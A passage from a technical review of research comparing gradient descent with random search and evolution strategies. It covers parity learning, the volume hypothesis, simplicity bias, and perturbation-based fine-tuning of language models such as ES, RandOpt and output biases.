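The gradient has a separate number for each weight, so it can identify the hidden bits even when the score of a guess cannot. In an example with five bits, the first two are the hidden ones, and the label is y = x₁x₂. A single neuron adds up the five bits, each with a weight of 1, and outputs the sum, or zero if the sum is negative. The loss is −y times the neuron's output, averaged over all 32 possible inputs. The derivative for weight i is then the average of −y × xᵢ, counting inputs with a negative sum as zero.

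For the first weight, y × x₁ = x₂, because x₁ × x₁ = 1. When the sum is positive, most of the bits are +1, so x₂ is more often +1 than −1, and the derivative is −3/16. For the third weight, y × x₃ = x₁x₂x₃. A positive sum gives much less information about a product of three bits, and the derivative is only 1/16. One step of gradient descent with a step size of 1 raises the weights of the first two bits, which are the hidden ones, to about 1.19 and lowers the other three weights to about 0.94.

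The same cancellation works for larger sets. Multiplying the label by a hidden bit leaves a product of k − 1 bits, while multiplying it by any other bit gives a product of k + 1 bits. The neuron's on–off pattern correlates more strongly with the shorter product. Mathematicians call these correlations Fourier coefficients, so Barak and colleagues call the difference between them a Fourier gap. In their example the gap is about n^(−(k−1)/2), and detecting it takes on the order of n^(k−1) examples.

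One neuron cannot compute a parity, but Barak and colleagues proved that SGD can train a somewhat wider two-layer network to do so. The proof requires starting weights of a special form and batches so large that the hidden bits stand out after a single step. In their experiments, training also worked with ordinary random starting weights and batches of one example.

The loss hardly changes in the meantime because the output depends on several weights at once. Barak and colleagues analysed a simplified network that multiplies k sums together, each over a separate group of bits containing one hidden bit. With k = 3 and a weight of w on each hidden bit, the correlation between output and label is w³, and w grows at the rate w². Starting from 0.1, w takes 5 units of time to reach 0.2, another 3 to reach 0.5 and 1 more to reach 1. The correlation at these four points is 0.001, 0.008, 0.125 and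 1. It takes more than half the total time to reach 0.01, although the weights have doubled by then.

In ordinary networks, Barak and colleagues tracked the largest change in any weight since the start of training. This change grew steadily while accuracy was still at chance, and it grew differently when the labels were pure noise. The weights therefore contained information about the hidden bits well before accuracy improved.

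Stumbling is the wrong description of SGD, but the gradient saves only limited work here. The number of steps still grows roughly as the statistical-query limit requires, and checking every set of k bits also takes about nᵏ trials. SGD is vastly more efficient than random search over weight settings, but a short program that tries sets of k bits could be about as efficient as SGD.

### Parities that gradient descent cannot learn

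If the hidden set can contain any number of the n input bits, there are 2ⁿ candidates, and a statistical-query learner needs either exponentially many queries or exponentially precise answers. In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) aim to close two gaps in this older result. First, it allows worst-case errors in the answers, whereas the noise in training is random. Second, it shows only that every algorithm fails on some parity, but in practice standard networks fail even on the parity of all the bits, where the set is already known.

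Shoshani and Shamir studied networks with one hidden layer, random starting weights and a little random noise added at each step. Such a network can compute the parity exactly if it has one more neuron than there are hidden bits, but they proved that gradient descent fails to learn any fixed parity that is large enough. At almost all weight settings, the gradient is exponentially small in the number of hidden bits, so the added noise dominates and training is close to a blind random walk. The constants in the proof are loose, and for a run of 1,000 steps it gives no guarantee below about 125 hidden bits, but in experiments gradient methods also fail on much smaller parities.

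Gradient descent may struggle to learn a parity even without bad local minima, which are points where every small change makes the loss worse although a better solution exists elsewhere. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, proved that a simplified kind of network can compute any parity and yet has no bad local minima, under a condition on the size of its weights. It does have very flat saddle points, where the slope is zero but some path leads down. For a parity of n bits, moving a small distance from a half-learned solution lowers the loss only in proportion to that distance raised to the power n/2 or more. With 50 bits, moving a distance of 0.1 lowers the loss by something like 10⁻²⁵, so the gradient along the way down is close to zero.

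Training is much easier when a partial solution already reduces the error. For the target x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, a network can first learn x₁ from its direct correlation with the target, then use x₁ to find x₂, and finally find x₃. The "leap" of a target is the largest number of new bits that a learner must find at once. This target has a leap of 1, while x₁x₂x₃ alone has a leap of 3. *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition* (2025) cites work that relates the leap to the training time of SGD. For a parity of k hidden bits among n inputs, *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) gives a conjectured number of steps that grows as n^(k−1). Telling the learner one of three hidden bits would therefore reduce the growth from n² to n.

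### Valiant's evolvability

Leslie Valiant's *Evolvability* (2009) applies learning theory to natural selection. In its model, an organism is a function that responds with +1 or −1 to each set of conditions, and an ideal function gives the best response. Performance is the average product of the two responses, so an organism that is always right scores 1 and one that is right half the time scores 0.

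In each generation, mutation produces a limited number of variants, and selection estimates their performance on a limited number of random conditions. If any variants beat the current organism by more than a fixed tolerance, one of them replaces it. Otherwise, a variant that performs about equally well replaces it. A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some mutation mechanism gets close to perfect performance for every function in the class, while the numbers of generations, variants and trials grow no faster than a power of n.

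Selection in this model depends only on each variant's average performance, which is a statistical query. Valiant therefore concluded that parities in general are not evolvable. He also proved that rules of the form "respond if all of these conditions hold" are evolvable when the conditions are random and independent. In 2008 Vitaly Feldman proved a converse, that any class learnable from queries about correlations with the target is also evolvable. In his proof the mutations imitate the steps of a learning algorithm, so the theorem applies to selection with a convenient mutation mechanism, which real genomes may not have.

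Gradient descent and blind mutation with selection thus face the same kind of limit. However, this equivalence does not account for slowdowns that grow only as a power of n, which matter a great deal with billions of weights.

### Guessing networks that fit the data

A sparse parity has one right answer, but many weight settings can fit ordinary training data, and some of them do badly on new data. Training may succeed because gradient descent favours the settings that do well on new data. The volume hypothesis instead holds that these settings fill most of the space of weight settings that fit the training data. If so, random search would find equally good networks, given enough time.

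In *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) compared SGD with guess and check, which tries random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. With few training examples, the networks found this way were about as accurate on new data as those trained by SGD. They got a similar result with a pattern search, which also uses no gradients.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this result to the starting weights. They used each method to produce 2,000 networks that could tell handwritten 0s from 7s on 16 training images. With weights drawn between −1 and 1, as in Chiang and colleagues' work, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%, while guess and check did no better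 than before.

The scale of the weights matters only to SGD. Multiplying a layer's weights by ten makes the outputs ten times larger but doesn't change the predicted label, which is all that guess and check uses. SGD uses the loss, and when the outputs are large, the loss is almost zero as soon as the labels are right. For example, a margin of 20 between the two outputs gives a loss of about two billionths. The gradient is then tiny too, so SGD in effect stops at the first solution that fits. Peleg and Hein also started SGD from networks that guess and check had found, which already fit the training data. With well-scaled weights, SGD improved nearly all of them on new images.

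This is good evidence that gradient descent itself contributes something, at least with so little data. Peleg and Hein could use at most 32 training examples because the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of examples. If each answer were a coin toss, one guess in 65,536 would fit 16 examples with two possible labels, and about one in four billion would fit 32.

Peleg and Hein also varied the size of the networks. Wider layers improved the networks that SGD found but hardly affected the random ones, so the benefit of width came from SGD. Additional layers made the random networks worse and never clearly helped SGD. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues studied matrix factorization, in which a product of matrices stands in for the layers of a network. They proved that guess and check gets worse at predicting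 new data as the matrices get wider, and that gradient descent is therefore better when the matrices are wide enough. They also proved that guess and check improves as the number of matrices grows, the opposite of what Peleg and Hein saw with additional layers. The effect of depth evidently depends on the model and the task.

### Counting the networks instead of guessing them

In *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used methods from molecular simulation instead of guessing. They treated the weights like particles and estimated how much of the weight space corresponds to each combination of training loss and test accuracy. On four tasks, typical networks with a low training loss matched or beat those SGD found, as the volume hypothesis predicts. In the journal version (2026), they report that the advantage was larger in narrower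 networks and, in one example, disappeared at a width of 1,000.

Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that these results conflict with Peleg and Hein's because the amounts of data differ. To test this, they had to find out how a typical network that fits the training data performs, even when random guessing has no realistic chance of finding one. They allowed each weight only two values, +1 and −1. Their smallest network has 75,958 weights and so 2^75,958 possible settings, a number with almost 23,000 digits. They estimated how many of these settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy, a count physicists call a density of states.

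The estimate comes from a random walk through the settings, using an algorithm that Fugao Wang and David Landau published in 2001. The walk keeps a running estimate of the count for every combination of accuracies, starting with all estimates equal. At each step it proposes flipping a few weights and computes the resulting accuracies. If the new combination has a lower estimated count than the current one, the walk moves there. Otherwise, it moves with a probability equal to the current estimate divided by the new one. It then raises the estimate for the combination it is in, which makes later visits there less likely.

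Suppose 900 settings have low accuracy and 100 have high accuracy. An ordinary random walk would spend 90% of its time in the low-accuracy group. Once the algorithm's estimates of the group sizes reach a ratio of 9 to 1, the walk accepts every proposed move from low to high accuracy but only one in nine in the other direction, so it spends equal time in both groups. Equal time indicates that the estimates are about right, and the algorithm then repeats the process with smaller corrections until the corrections are negligible. Because the walk visits small groups as often as large ones, the method can compare group sizes that differ by many orders of magnitude.

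The number of networks that classify every training image correctly peaks sharply at one level of test accuracy, so a network chosen at random from them would almost certainly be near that level. Pakman and colleagues compared this typical random solution with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training examples at every step. They used three networks and two sets of images, handwritten digits (MNIST) and clothing (Fashion-MNIST), each with ten categories. The table gives the accuracy on new images, in per cent, for the typical random solution and for gradient descent.

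| Network and images | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, MNIST | 28.5 v 58.7 | 66.6 v 83.2 | 75.0 v 88.5 |
| Deeper, MNIST | 29.5 v 55.2 | 70.5 v 78.8 | 72.9 v 85.5 |
| Wider, MNIST | 30.9 v 59.5 | 68.7 v 84.1 | 77.1 v 89.0 |
| Base, Fashion-MNIST | 31.7 v 58.8 | 62.1 v 76.5 | 67.3 v 76.4 |
| Deeper, Fashion-MNIST | 32.4 v 53.6 | 61.5 v 72.8 | 65.6 v 71.0 |
| Wider, Fashion-MNIST | 33.4 v 61.2 | 62.0 v 77.5 | 68.1 v 79.6 |

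For the base network on MNIST, the accuracy gap between gradient descent and the typical random solution shrinks from 30.2 points with 30 training examples to 16.6 and then to 13.5 with 600. Guessing among ten categories gives 10% accuracy. With 30 examples, gradient descent gains 48.7 points over chance and the typical random solution gains 18.5. With 600 examples, the gains are 78.5 and 65 points, so most of the accuracy comes from the layout of the network and the requirement to fit the data, not the gradient.

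The trend is not uniform. For the deeper network on MNIST, the gap falls from 25.7 points to 8.3, then rises to 12.6. Gaps also tend to shrink when both accuracies approach 100%. For the base network on MNIST, the typical random solution makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 examples and 2.2 times as many with 600, so gradient descent's advantage grows when measured by errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the same ratio falls from 1.7 to 1.4, partly because gradient descent did not become more accurate when the data doubled from 300 to 600 examples.

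The amount of data probably explains only part of the disagreement. Pakman and colleagues place the experiments of Yang and colleagues in a "high sample regime", but those training sets had only 40 to 2,500 examples, which overlaps with the range Pakman and colleagues tested. Where the two ranges overlap, Yang and colleagues found that typical networks were as good as those trained by SGD, whereas Pakman and colleagues found them worse in every case. The two groups also used different tasks and different kinds of weights, and nobody has yet varied these one at a time.

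In the same experiments, full-batch gradient descent, which does not choose examples at random, did better than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. This is some evidence that anything gradient descent contributed here did not come from noisy batches. Other proposed explanations for good performance on new data are a preference for small weights and a preference for flat regions, where small changes in the weights hardly affect the loss. The Chair for Mathematical Foundations of Artificial Intelligence's *Paper Deep Dive* (2026) summarises work by Matveev, Fojtík and colleagues, who found that these two preferences can conflict and that neither is a sufficient explanation.

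### Simplicity bias

The volume hypothesis does not explain why good solutions should fill so much of the space. A likely reason is simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. A single neuron shows this bias. Suppose it outputs yes if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive, where each input is +1 or −1 and w₁, w₂ and b are drawn at random between −1 and 1. There are 16 possible yes-or-no functions of two such inputs. The six simplest, which ignore at least one input, each fill 1/12 of the space. Eight others, such as "both inputs are +1", each fill 1/16. The remaining two, the parity x₁x₂ and its opposite, fill none of it.

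Larger networks can compute parities, but the differences in volume become much more extreme. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) studied which functions random networks produce. As Pakman and colleagues describe the results, a function's probability can fall roughly exponentially as its complexity rises. Mingard and colleagues also moved networks towards a "chaotic" regime, in which small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer. This weakened the bias towards simple functions and made the networks worse on new data.

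Simplicity bias also explains how random guessing can work in networks with far more weights than examples. If the target function fills a fraction p of weight space, guess and check needs about 1/p guesses at most, so it effectively chooses among about 1/p functions. By standard learning theory, the number of examples needed then grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, and the number of weights affects it only through p. For p = 10⁻⁶, roughly 340 examples are enough for an error rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence.

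Pakman and colleagues therefore regard the volume hypothesis as a consequence of simplicity bias. They argue that volume by itself is a poor explanation, because how well a solution does on new data depends on what those data are. A bias towards simple functions helps only if the task has a simple solution of the kind the network favours. On a large parity task, a typical network that fits a small training set would be useless on new inputs, even though a person can state the rule in one sentence.

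Researchers also differ in which volume they measure. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) estimate the volumes of individual minima, the regions of low loss around particular solutions. They point out that good solutions could fill most of the space even if each minimum were small, provided there were enough of them, so finding that gradient descent reached a small minimum would not refute the hypothesis.

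### Why these tests do not reach large models

The networks that Pakman and colleagues counted had at most 151,862 weights, each with two possible values, and used at most 600 of the 60,000 training examples in MNIST. The largest case took 645 hours of computation. They also searched only a range of test accuracies about ten points wide around the peak found in trial runs, so they could have missed a separate peak elsewhere. Extending the trend to models with billions of finely adjustable weights would require assuming that the gap keeps narrowing, but it widened for the deeper network on MNIST.

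All the volume experiments compare networks that fit their training data perfectly or nearly so. A language model, by contrast, sees much of its pretraining text only once or a few times and never predicts every next word with certainty, so it is unclear which random networks would make a fair comparison. Random networks with the same training loss are one option, but no known method can produce such a network.

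Barak and colleagues' parity experiments also leave open how far tasks such as language processing and programming contain parity-like problems, in which several pieces have to be right before any of them helps. Predicting text offers a lot of partial credit, since knowing which words are common lowers the loss, and so does knowing which words tend to follow one another. Gradient descent should do well on such material, but neither line of experiments measures how much worse random search would do from scratch. For large models, researchers can make that comparison only near weights that training has already found, where random changes sometimes improve the score.

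## Experiments that perturb and select the weights of language models

Pretraining uses gradient descent to turn random weights into a working language model. Since 2025, several groups have improved pretrained models by adding random numbers to the weights and scoring the results. This resembles trying many settings of billions of weights and keeping those that score well, though the experiments differ in what they keep. These methods often work about as well as reinforcement learning, but researchers dispute how much of the improvement comes from the changed weights.

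### From thousands of perturbations to thirty

When Salimans and colleagues used ES to play Atari games in 2017, researchers applied the method to networks with a few million weights at most. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) reports that Zhang and colleagues trained an image classifier with about three million weights that year, and that ES came close to SGD when the population of perturbed networks was large enough. It gives the populations of that period as 10,000 or more, while *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives 1,440 as the largest that Salimans and colleagues used. With populations of either size, training billions of weights seemed out of reach, because more weights seemed to require more perturbations.

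Qiu and colleagues found that 30 perturbations per step were enough to fine-tune (train further) pretrained models with up to eight billion weights. Their main test was Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, it can reach 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 with 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. Each perturbed network always chose the token (a word or piece of a word) it rated most probable, so differences in reward came from the weights, not from random sampling.

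They also replaced each reward in the ES rule with its z-score, the number of standard deviations it is above or below the population's average. The weights then move towards perturbations that did better than average and away from those that did worse. To save memory, the program adds the random numbers to the model's only copy of the weights, scores the result and subtracts them again, so each perturbed network exists only while it is being tested. The program stores only the seed of the random number generator and uses it to recreate each perturbation when averaging them.

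Qiu and colleagues compared ES with PPO and GRPO, two reinforcement learning methods that refine REINFORCE. GRPO samples several answers to each question and compares each answer's reward with the average reward for that question. On seven models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, ES raised Countdown accuracy by an average of 36 points, GRPO by 21 and PPO by 18, with the same number of training evaluations. The researchers used the same ES settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each one.

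Large populations remained slow because every perturbation needs its own version of every weight matrix. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, builds each perturbation from far fewer random numbers. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns normally needs 16 million random numbers, but multiplying a column of 4,000 by a row of 4,000 fills it from only 8,000. The entries of each perturbation are then closely related, but the average over a large population is not restricted in this way. For models with billions of weights, the method makes ES about a hundred times faster at large population sizes. With a model of 1.5 billion weights and equal time on the same hardware, EGGROLL reached 35% on Countdown, compared with 23% for GRPO.

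### Conflicting results against reinforcement learning

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison using Qiu and colleagues' ES code and a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems, and GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight cases. Most gaps were three or four points, but on Countdown with a Llama model of one billion weights, GRPO reached 37.6% and ES 15.2%.

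For the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights, Qiu and colleagues report Countdown scores of 37.3% for ES and at best 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi and colleagues report 53.0% for ES and 56.4% for GRPO with the same model. The GRPO score is almost four times as high in the second paper, so a weak GRPO baseline probably explains much of the large advantage for ES in the first. ES still seems competitive, which is surprising for a method that uses 30 scores per step and no derivatives.

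While training the Qwen model on Countdown, Abdi and colleagues also tested it on HellaSwag to see what happened to abilities that the reward did not measure. HellaSwag is a benchmark that asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable under GRPO. Under ES, it kept falling after Countdown accuracy had come near its peak at about 200 steps, and it ended about 10% below its best level.

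After 500 steps, ES had moved the weights about a thousand times as far from their starting point as GRPO had. GRPO changed about 95% of the weights by less than a millionth, while ES changed most of them by more. Abdi and colleagues suggest that these large, widespread changes cause the forgetting. They tested one model on one older ability, so the size of the effect for other models and abilities is uncertain.

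In a different experiment, Qiu and colleagues had rewarded a model with seven billion weights for short answers and found that ES changed its output probabilities less than GRPO did. At similar rewards, a standard measure of the change from the original model was 0.27 for ES and 1.38 for GRPO. The results need not conflict, since a large random change to the weights may hardly affect the answers to one kind of question and still damage the answers to another.

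### Guessing around a pretrained model

ES and GRPO take hundreds of steps, each starting where the last one ended. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested how far a single round of guessing can get. They drew random perturbations of a pretrained model's weights w and measured the solution density, which is the proportion that improve the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = probability that s(w + σε) ≥ s(w) + m

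Here s is accuracy on some task, ε is a list of random numbers and σ is 0.001. Solution density concerns only weights close to those of one trained network, whereas the volume hypothesis is about the whole space of weights.

In the Qwen 2.5 family, solution density rose steadily with model size. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, none of 500 perturbations of the model with half a billion weights matched or beat the original, but 64% did for the model with 32 billion. On Countdown, the proportion rose from 8% to 60%. Gan and Isola compare the small models to a haystack with a needle in it and the large ones to a thicket of good solutions.

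A perturbation with no real effect on a model's ability would still meet a margin of zero about half the time, because small accidental changes in the model's answers would leave its score at or above the original. The rise from 0% to 60% at this margin therefore mostly shows that large models tolerate random changes better. The proportion of perturbations that gained five points or more also rose with size, which is stronger evidence of improvement, although some of those gains will be luck too.

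Gan and Isola also found that a perturbation that helped with one task often hurt another. They ranked 500 perturbed networks on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming and chemistry, and the rankings for different tasks agreed less as the models grew.

Their training method, RandOpt, uses both findings. It draws 5,000 perturbations, scores each perturbed network on 200 training questions and keeps the best 50. All 50 then answer each new question, and RandOpt returns the most common answer. On Countdown, RandOpt raised the score of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights, from 64.8% to 85.0%. With the same training computation, ES reached 71.0%, PPO 69.0% and GRPO 68.5%. RandOpt can run the 5,000 tests at once because they don't depend on each other.

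Voting accounts for part of RandOpt's lead, since the other methods gave a single answer. Gan and Isola acknowledge this, and when they let the other methods also vote over 50 answers, all three rose to about 79%. RandOpt did much worse with only its best network than with 50. In their single-answer Countdown tests, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights scored 27.5% with GRPO and 44.2% with ES. These results fall between those of Qiu and colleagues and those of Abdi and colleagues, another sign of how much these baselines vary.

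Better formatting accounts for another part of the gain. A strict checker marks a correct number as wrong if the model puts it in the wrong place. Gan and Isola examined 1,319 GSM8K answers from a model with three billion weights and found that RandOpt gained 19.0 points by fixing the format and 12.3 by correcting wrong answers. GRPO's gains were a similar mixture.

### Random biases on a frozen model

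In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the gains, then removed more and more of the perturbation to see what the gains depended on. They began by perturbing only one component in the model's first layer. On Countdown with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, perturbing any one of the components they tried gave at least 85% of the improvement from perturbing all seven billion weights.

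Dufour and colleagues then tried leaving the weights unchanged. A language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary and turns these scores into probabilities. They drew a random number, or bias, for each token and added it to that token's logit throughout every answer. Adding 2 makes a token about 7.4 times as probable relative to a token with no bias. One set of biases might favour "so" over "therefore", or a bracket over a space. They scored many such sets on 200 questions, kept the best 50 and combined the resulting answers by vote, as RandOpt does with perturbed weights.

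On Countdown, the unmodified model scored 66.6%. Weight perturbation reached 91.7% with 5,000 guesses, and output biases reached 90.7% with 1,000. Dufour and colleagues also tried ordinary sampling, in which the unmodified model answers each question 50 times with some randomness and the most common answer is used. This reached 92.1% without any search or selection. Gan and Isola had reported only 66.8% for sampling with voting on the same model and task. Compared with the higher figure, weight perturbation has no advantage over sampling.

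The number of guesses matters on some tasks. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, output biases beat weight perturbation by 81.3% to 74.7% when both used 1,000 guesses, but weight perturbation reached 80.7% with 5,000. A separate comparison used 5,000 guesses for both methods and kept to Gan and Isola's original code and settings. It gave these accuracies for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, in per cent:

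| Task | Unmodified model | Weight perturbation | Output biases | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.8 | 91.6 | 92.0 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.6 | 90.0 | 89.0 |
| MATH-500 | 51.0 | 70.0 | 72.7 | 67.3 |
| OlympiadBench (harder mathematics) | 27.0 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 62.8 | 73.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 |
| ROCStories (reordering sentences) | 64.0 | 64.7 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
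| USPTO (classifying reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 39.8 | 36.3 |

Across four models and seven tasks, the difference between weight perturbation and output biases was within the range of chance in 22 of 28 cases. Output biases were clearly better in three cases and clearly worse in three.

Selection helps when a model is weak. With 5,000 guesses on Countdown, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights reached 33.2% with weight perturbation and 40.4% with output biases, but only 24.9% with sampling and voting. If most of a model's attempts are wrong, the most common answer is often wrong too, so it helps to remove the worst perturbed models before voting. Selection can also keep perturbed models that are useless. On the chemistry task, both kinds of perturbation brought every Qwen model to exactly 31.9%, which is the score for always naming the most common type of reaction.

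Dufour and colleagues also checked whether the selected OLMo networks were better than the rest on Countdown. On new questions, selected networks averaged 69.7%, randomly chosen ones 69.4%, and the unperturbed model 67.7%. The best network gained 11 points on the questions used for selection but only 2.4 on new ones. Luck can produce a gap this large. If 5,000 equally good networks had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, the top score would be about 11 points above the average.

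The two methods may behave so similarly because small changes to the weights affect the answers mainly by shifting the logits. Dufour and colleagues calculated these shifts from the derivatives, treating the logits as linear in the weights. At Gan and Isola's usual perturbation size, the calculation predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a perturbation changed the model's top-ranked token. At four times that size, it predicted 47.2%.

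The reply undermines the claim that RandOpt's gains come from experts in the surrounding weights. It does not refute the measurements of solution density, and Dufour and colleagues accept that the surrounding weights may contain useful structure. Their language experiments also stop at seven billion weights, whereas Gan and Isola found the highest densities at 32 billion. But biasing the outputs of a frozen model adds no new computation inside the network, so where biases work as well as weight perturbation, the ability to solve the puzzles must already have been in the pretrained model.

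### When every offspring is worse than its parent

RandOpt depends on some perturbed networks being better than the original, but ES apparently does not. In *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) used ES to fine-tune Qwen 2.5 7B for 500 steps on Countdown and, in a separate run, on small Sudoku puzzles. At each step they scored 30 perturbed networks, which they call offspring, all on the same 800 problems. They also scored the unperturbed parent, which ES does not normally require. At first a good share of the offspring beat the parent. Partway through training that share fell to about zero, but the parent kept improving.

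The two-weight loss from the theory section, (w₁ − 3)² + (w₂ + 1)², can reproduce the effect. Suppose training has reached (2.8, −0.9), where the loss is 0.05, and ES tries the four perturbations (±0.5, ±0.5). The change in each offspring's loss is the sum of one part from the slope at the parent and one from the curvature of the loss surface.

| Offspring | Change from slope | Change from curvature | Loss |
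|---|---|---|---|
| (3.3, −0.4) | −0.1 | +0.5 | 0.45 |
| (3.3, −1.4) | −0.3 | +0.5 | 0.25 |
| (2.3, −0.4) | +0.3 | +0.5 | 0.85 |
| (2.3, −1.4) | +0.1 | +0.5 | 0.65 |

All four offspring have at least five times the parent's loss because they overshoot the minimum, so Rechenberg's keep-if-better scheme would reject them all. But the curvature adds the same 0.5 to each offspring's loss, so the differences between their losses come entirely from the slope. The ES formula therefore gives the exact downhill direction, (0.4, −0.2). With a step size of 0.1, the parent moves to (2.84, −0.92), where the loss is 0.032.

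Dailey and colleagues found the same three ingredients in the language model, the first of which is curvature. They took saved copies of the model from different stages of training and perturbed each one 300 times, at a range of sizes. Before fine-tuning, larger perturbations made the scores more varied but hardly changed their average. After 100 steps, larger perturbations clearly lowered the average. By step 500 on Sudoku, offspring made with perturbations of the size used in training scored several standard deviations below the parent.

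The second ingredient is that bad offspring still provide information. Directions that did better than others at a small perturbation size also tended to do better at a large one, even where every offspring was worse than the parent. Dailey and colleagues attribute this to random perturbations having nearly the same length in spaces with many dimensions. With seven billion weights, the lengths typically differ by about one part in 100,000. If the reward curves downward about equally in all directions, every offspring loses almost the same amount, as in the table.

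The third ingredient is averaging. In the simplest version of their model, where the reward changes in a straight line with the weights, one ES step has these two parts:

movement along the gradient = α

sideways movement = α√((d − 1)/N)

Here α is the step size, d is the number of weights and N is the number of offspring. Dailey and colleagues call the first part signal and the second noise. Averaging more offspring reduces the noise but does not change the expected signal. With seven billion weights and 30 offspring, the model moves about 15,000 times as far sideways as uphill in reward.

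Sideways movement does little harm if the step is short enough. At the settings Dailey and colleagues used (σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005), each perturbation has a length of about 84 and the averaged step about 7.6. The reward lost to curvature grows with the square of the distance, so by their formulas the averaged step loses about 1/120 as much as a typical offspring does. The next parent can therefore be better than the current one even when all the offspring are worse.

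Their fuller model explains why ES does not simply use smaller perturbations. The model's accuracy fluctuates with tiny changes in the weights, because a small change can tip individual answers from right to wrong. If s is the size of these fluctuations, g the gradient and Q the matrix of curvatures, the expected movement along the gradient is

signal = α‖g‖ / √(‖g‖² + σ² tr(Q²)/2 + s²/σ²)

where tr(Q²) measures the overall strength of the curvature. When σ is small, s²/σ² is large, and the fluctuations hide the difference between good and bad directions. When σ is large, the curvature term dominates. The best value lies in between, where σ⁴ = 2s²/tr(Q²). In the experiments, perturbations a quarter or a tenth of the usual size produced more offspring that beat the parent, but the training run made much less progress.

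Dailey and colleagues also tested whether one good direction would be enough. At each step they picked the best of the 30 offspring, shrank its perturbation to the length of a normal ES step and moved the parent by that amount. The model improved, but clearly less than with the weighted average. Their straight-line model predicts roughly this result, because the best of 30 random directions, shrunk to the same length, moves the parent only about 37% as far along the gradient as the average does. In the two-weight example the difference is tiny, with a loss of 0.033 instead of 0.032, because two dimensions leave little room for sideways movement.

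Further tests support the averaging account. Dailey and colleagues took 30 separate ES steps from each saved copy of the model at each of several population sizes. The average improvement rose with population size and levelled off at around 30, while the step length continued to shrink. They also cite Hoy and colleagues' finding that the total distance ES moves a language model's weights matches that of a random walk to within a few per cent. This fits the large weight changes that Abdi and colleagues measured. Sideways movement that does not harm Sudoku performance may still damage other abilities, because the reward does not penalize that damage, though none of these papers tests the link directly.

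### What the procedures retain

RandOpt tries 5,000 weight settings, keeps the 50 with the best scores and discards the rest. Yet the results of Dufour and colleagues suggest that the settings it keeps are often little better than the others. They also averaged the weights of selected networks into a single model, which reached only 68.4% on Countdown. Most of the benefit came from combining the votes of 50 different networks.

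The phrase describes ES badly. In the later part of Dailey and colleagues' runs, no offspring scored better than the parent, and ES never retains its offspring anyway. Bad offspring count as much as good ones in the average that moves the parent. In the two-weight example, two offspring lie in opposite directions from the parent, and their losses of 0.25 and 0.85 are equally far from the average loss of 0.55. With z-scores, both push the weights in the same direction by the same amount.

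The phrase is accurate if it means that ES retains directions that did well compared with other directions, but it then describes measuring a slope rather than trying out solutions and keeping the successful ones. As in Campbell's model, ES produces variation that the score does not steer, but ES does not retain the successful variants.

Dailey and colleagues draw the bolder conclusion that the mechanism differs from gradient descent, and they call it a paradigm shift. In their favour, 30 offspring give a very poor estimate of a gradient with seven billion components. Sarkar and colleagues proved that ES approaches gradient ascent on the reward in very large networks, but only if the total length of the perturbations shrinks towards zero, and a length of 84 is far from zero. In Dailey and colleagues' own equations, however, all movement averages out except movement along the gradient. ES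 with 30 offspring therefore looks more like a very noisy way of following the gradient than an alternative to it.

### What gradient descent had already supplied

Nearly all the successes started from weights that gradient descent had produced. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to language models that had not been pretrained, accuracy stayed near zero at every size. RandOpt also did not help GPT-2, a pretrained model with only 0.1 billion weights.

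One experiment isolated the effect of pretraining with a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 perturbed networks continued a straight line correctly. After pretraining on a mixture of straight lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes, the perturbed networks continued the line in different ways, and some fitted it well. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network already predicted them almost perfectly, so perturbing its weights brought no further improvement. Perturbations seem to be useful when they switch the network between things it has already learned to do.

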